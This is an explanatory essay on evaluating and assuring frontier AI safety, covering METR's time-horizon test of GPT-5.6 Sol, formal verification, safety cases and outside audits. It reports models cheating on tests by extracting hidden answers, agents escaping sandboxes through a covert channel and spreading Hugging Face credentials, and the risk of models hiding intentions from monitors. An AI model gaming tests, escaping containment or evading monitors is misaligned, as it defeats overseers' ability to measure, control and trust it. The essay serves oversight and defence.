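Even measuring what a model can do is becoming difficult. METR uses a "50% time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person two hours. The eWeek article *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model runs.

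When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol could not have done the task honestly |
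| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are representative |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Cheating takes as much ability as an honest solution |

The upper end of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the situation to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

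A model that cheats on a test by exploiting a bug in the test environment to get hidden answers has shown some skill at getting around barriers. This is useful evidence for somebody designing a sandbox, although the standard scoring treats it as a failure.

METR still judged that Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion partly relied on the developer's own evidence.

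METR also found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. It said it could become more concerned if future models appeared to misbehave much less. A fall in detected cases from 50 to 5, for example, could mean that the model is cheating one-tenth as often or that the monitors are catching one-tenth as much of its cheating. METR believes outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to find out which.

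### Proving that software is correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. Unlike a test, a proof covers every possible input.

The company's limit of 100 kilobytes a second is a simple example. Suppose a gate counts the outgoing bytes, resets the count to zero every second, and lets a message through only if the new count would be at most 100,000. The count starts at zero, each reset returns it to zero, and no message can take it above 100,000, so it never exceeds the limit. The proof does not depend on the model, so it holds for a model of any ability.

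However, the company may have proved something slightly different from what it wanted. A model could send 100,000 bytes just before a reset and another 100,000 just after, for a total of 200,000 bytes within a fraction of a second. Copying two terabytes of weights would still take about 231 days, but a company that needed to prevent short bursts would have the wrong specification. The proof also assumes that the clock is right and that all outgoing data passes through the gate.

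The best-known proof about a complete operating system kernel is for seL4, which is very small. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what the specification allows. This rules out whole classes of flaws, such as writing past the end of an area of memory. The proof took about 20 person-years and uncovered well over 100 flaws that testing had missed. Later work proved that, on some processors, seL4 stops programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission.

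These proofs assume that the hardware works as documented, that somebody has set the permissions correctly, and that some start-up code is correct. They also leave out timing channels, so they do not rule out the kind of covert channel that OpenAI's agents found.

Verification is practical for seL4 because the kernel is small. The Linux kernel, with over 20 million lines, is about 2,300 times as large, so at the same rate it would take

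2,300 × 20 = 46,000 person-years.

Formal verification suits a container because engineers can keep it small and state exactly what it must do, such as stop one program from writing to another's memory. A neural network is much harder to verify because its rules come from training and nobody designs them to be easy to analyse. Researchers have proved properties of small networks, including ones with 300 artificial neurons that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, but leading language models are vastly larger. A bigger obstacle is that a proof needs a precise specification, and nobody has defined harm precisely enough to write one.

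### Provable safety for AI systems

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a way to avoid part of this problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or at least calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

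Proofs are attractive mainly because they can be very hard to find but easy to check. A short program can check a proof written by an AI system far more capable than the people who wrote the program, and an invalid proof fails the check however persuasive it sounds. This would help when testers are less able than the system. The halting problem does not rule out this approach, because people could reject any plan that came without a proof.

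Critics focus on the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that researchers can at best prove things about rough approximations of the physical world. For example, proving a new drug harmless would require an accurate mathematical model of the human body. If the model leaves out a side effect, the drug can hurt patients even though the proof is valid. An AI system that searches millions of plans for one that passes verification may also choose one that exploits the model's mistakes.

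Progress since 2024 has been clearest in finding proofs. That year, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems with proofs that a computer could check. In 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle solved five. Better provers could greatly reduce the work of verification, which took 20 person-years for seL4, so developers could verify more of the software around their models. But they help much less with deciding what to prove or describing the world accurately, the tasks to which the critics' objection applies.

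### A safety case for one training run

Because neither tests nor proofs cover everything, many industries combine their evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British regulators began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

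A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Suppose the company wants to train its research model for another six weeks. Its main claim is that the model will not seriously damage any outside computer during the run. It argues that the model is unlikely to get out, that staff would stop it in time if it did, and that the training does not encourage it to try. The evidence in the table is invented.

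| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach outside computers | The cluster has no internet connection, and a red team of AI models found no way out in four weeks | Somebody connects a new service, or the model becomes more capable than the red team |
| Staff would stop an escaped model in time | In 50 unannounced drills, the slowest response took 40 minutes | A real escape is harder to notice than the drills |
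| Training does not reward attempts to escape | Reviewers found no impossible tasks in a random sample of 2,000 | Impossible tasks are rare, or concentrated in a part that the sample missed |

Writing the argument down makes a missing step easier to see. The drills show that staff respond within 40 minutes, but the claim also depends on serious damage taking longer than that. OpenAI's agents took only 26 minutes to start sharing Hugging Face's credentials. The company therefore needs a faster response or more evidence that the model could do little damage in 40 minutes.

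A safety case can also look stronger than it is because it has many steps. If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true, and the company is 95% sure of each, it should be only

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

sure of the conclusion.

Evidence for a single claim can also vary in quality. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face attack, and the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape. But OpenAI already knew about that attack and could have designed the system to catch it. In September, a model got onto the live internet during training. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence because nobody had prepared for that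 event, but it is only one case.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

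The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* outlines the technical safeguards. Developers should check training tasks, penalize models that exploit their test environments, and stop a run if the model recognizes tests more often than a preset limit allows. They should attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. Graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training could then teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors.

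Under the guidelines described in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run should also answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks these measures would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of the blogger's objections is to relying on a list of known problems, which Jackson and colleagues also consider a weakness of traditional risk assessment. The blogger also wants developers to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. This seems right, because a blocked attempt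 is evidence against the claim that training does not encourage escapes.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not govern how employees or customers use a finished model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the idea by requiring one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release.

Evidence about a new training run often comes from smaller ones. While its largest planned run was on hold in August, OpenAI used smaller-scale training to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. This is sensible, but it assumes that the larger run will not produce behaviour absent from the smaller ones. The public also had little chance to assess OpenAI's evidence before the company resumed frontier training on October 1, because it did not publish its account of the new containment until October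 23.

### Authors who look for confirmation

Other industries have found that people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the work had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The manufacturer had left more than 40% of the identified hazards open, and nobody had properly challenged the result.

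AI developers have similar reasons to look for confirmation. A delayed run is expensive, and the engineers who know most about the safeguards usually built them.

The remedy is for someone independent, with enough skill, time and access, to try to prove the safety case wrong. One version of this is the request in OpenAI's guidelines for written dissents that describe how a run could fail. The company with the research model could give a separate team two weeks to look for errors in its safety case, and reward the team for finding them whether or not the run goes ahead. Some of the team's objections may turn out to be unimportant, but investigating one of these would do much less harm than an escape.

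Vetoes help less if the people who hold them depend on each other. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, OpenAI's safety teams now report to an executive responsible for both research and safety. This may help safety staff learn about problems early and influence how researchers train a model. But it also makes a veto by the head of safety less independent, since that person may have to block their own manager's plans.

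### What outside auditors could check

An outside auditor is less dependent on the developer if the developer cannot control what the auditor sees and publishes. METR's June evaluation did not meet this condition, because METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

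Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, can get much better access. Anthropic promised in September to give such evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access depends on what each evaluation needs, which thezvi considers weaker than what Altman promised.

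Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their safeguards, whether difficult tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything it learns only from conversations with employees. These terms still favour OpenAI, but readers can at least learn that something is missing.

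OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the voluntary White House accord, which calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An Illinois law will require audits from 2028, so until then developers' main commitments are voluntary.

An auditor with good access could check some parts of the company's safety case much more easily than others.

| Claim | How an auditor could check it | What would remain uncertain |
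|---|---|---|
| The monitoring system covered the whole run | Compare its records with records of computer use | Activity missing from both sets of records |
| Staff answer alerts quickly | Trigger alerts without warning | Whether the system raises an alert when it should |
| Nobody has changed the records of what agents did | Compare them with copies that nobody can alter | Anything the system never recorded |
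| Training does not reward attempts to escape | Examine the training tasks and test several versions of the model | Whether the model learned to attempt escapes in some unexpected way |

Random checks are not enough for rare misconduct. Suppose ten of 100,000 records show an agent attempting sabotage, and the auditor reads 500 chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one of the ten is only

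1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 5%.

The auditor therefore needs to search for suspicious records, probably with an AI system, and then has to establish how many that system misses.

Auditors also need an agreed standard to check against. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed that companies be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed capability limit. It wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its models, but they come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

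An embedded auditor could rerun the code and confirm the figures. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not reflect improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. An auditor could therefore confirm that a model was below the limit even though it had become much better at escaping its sandbox.
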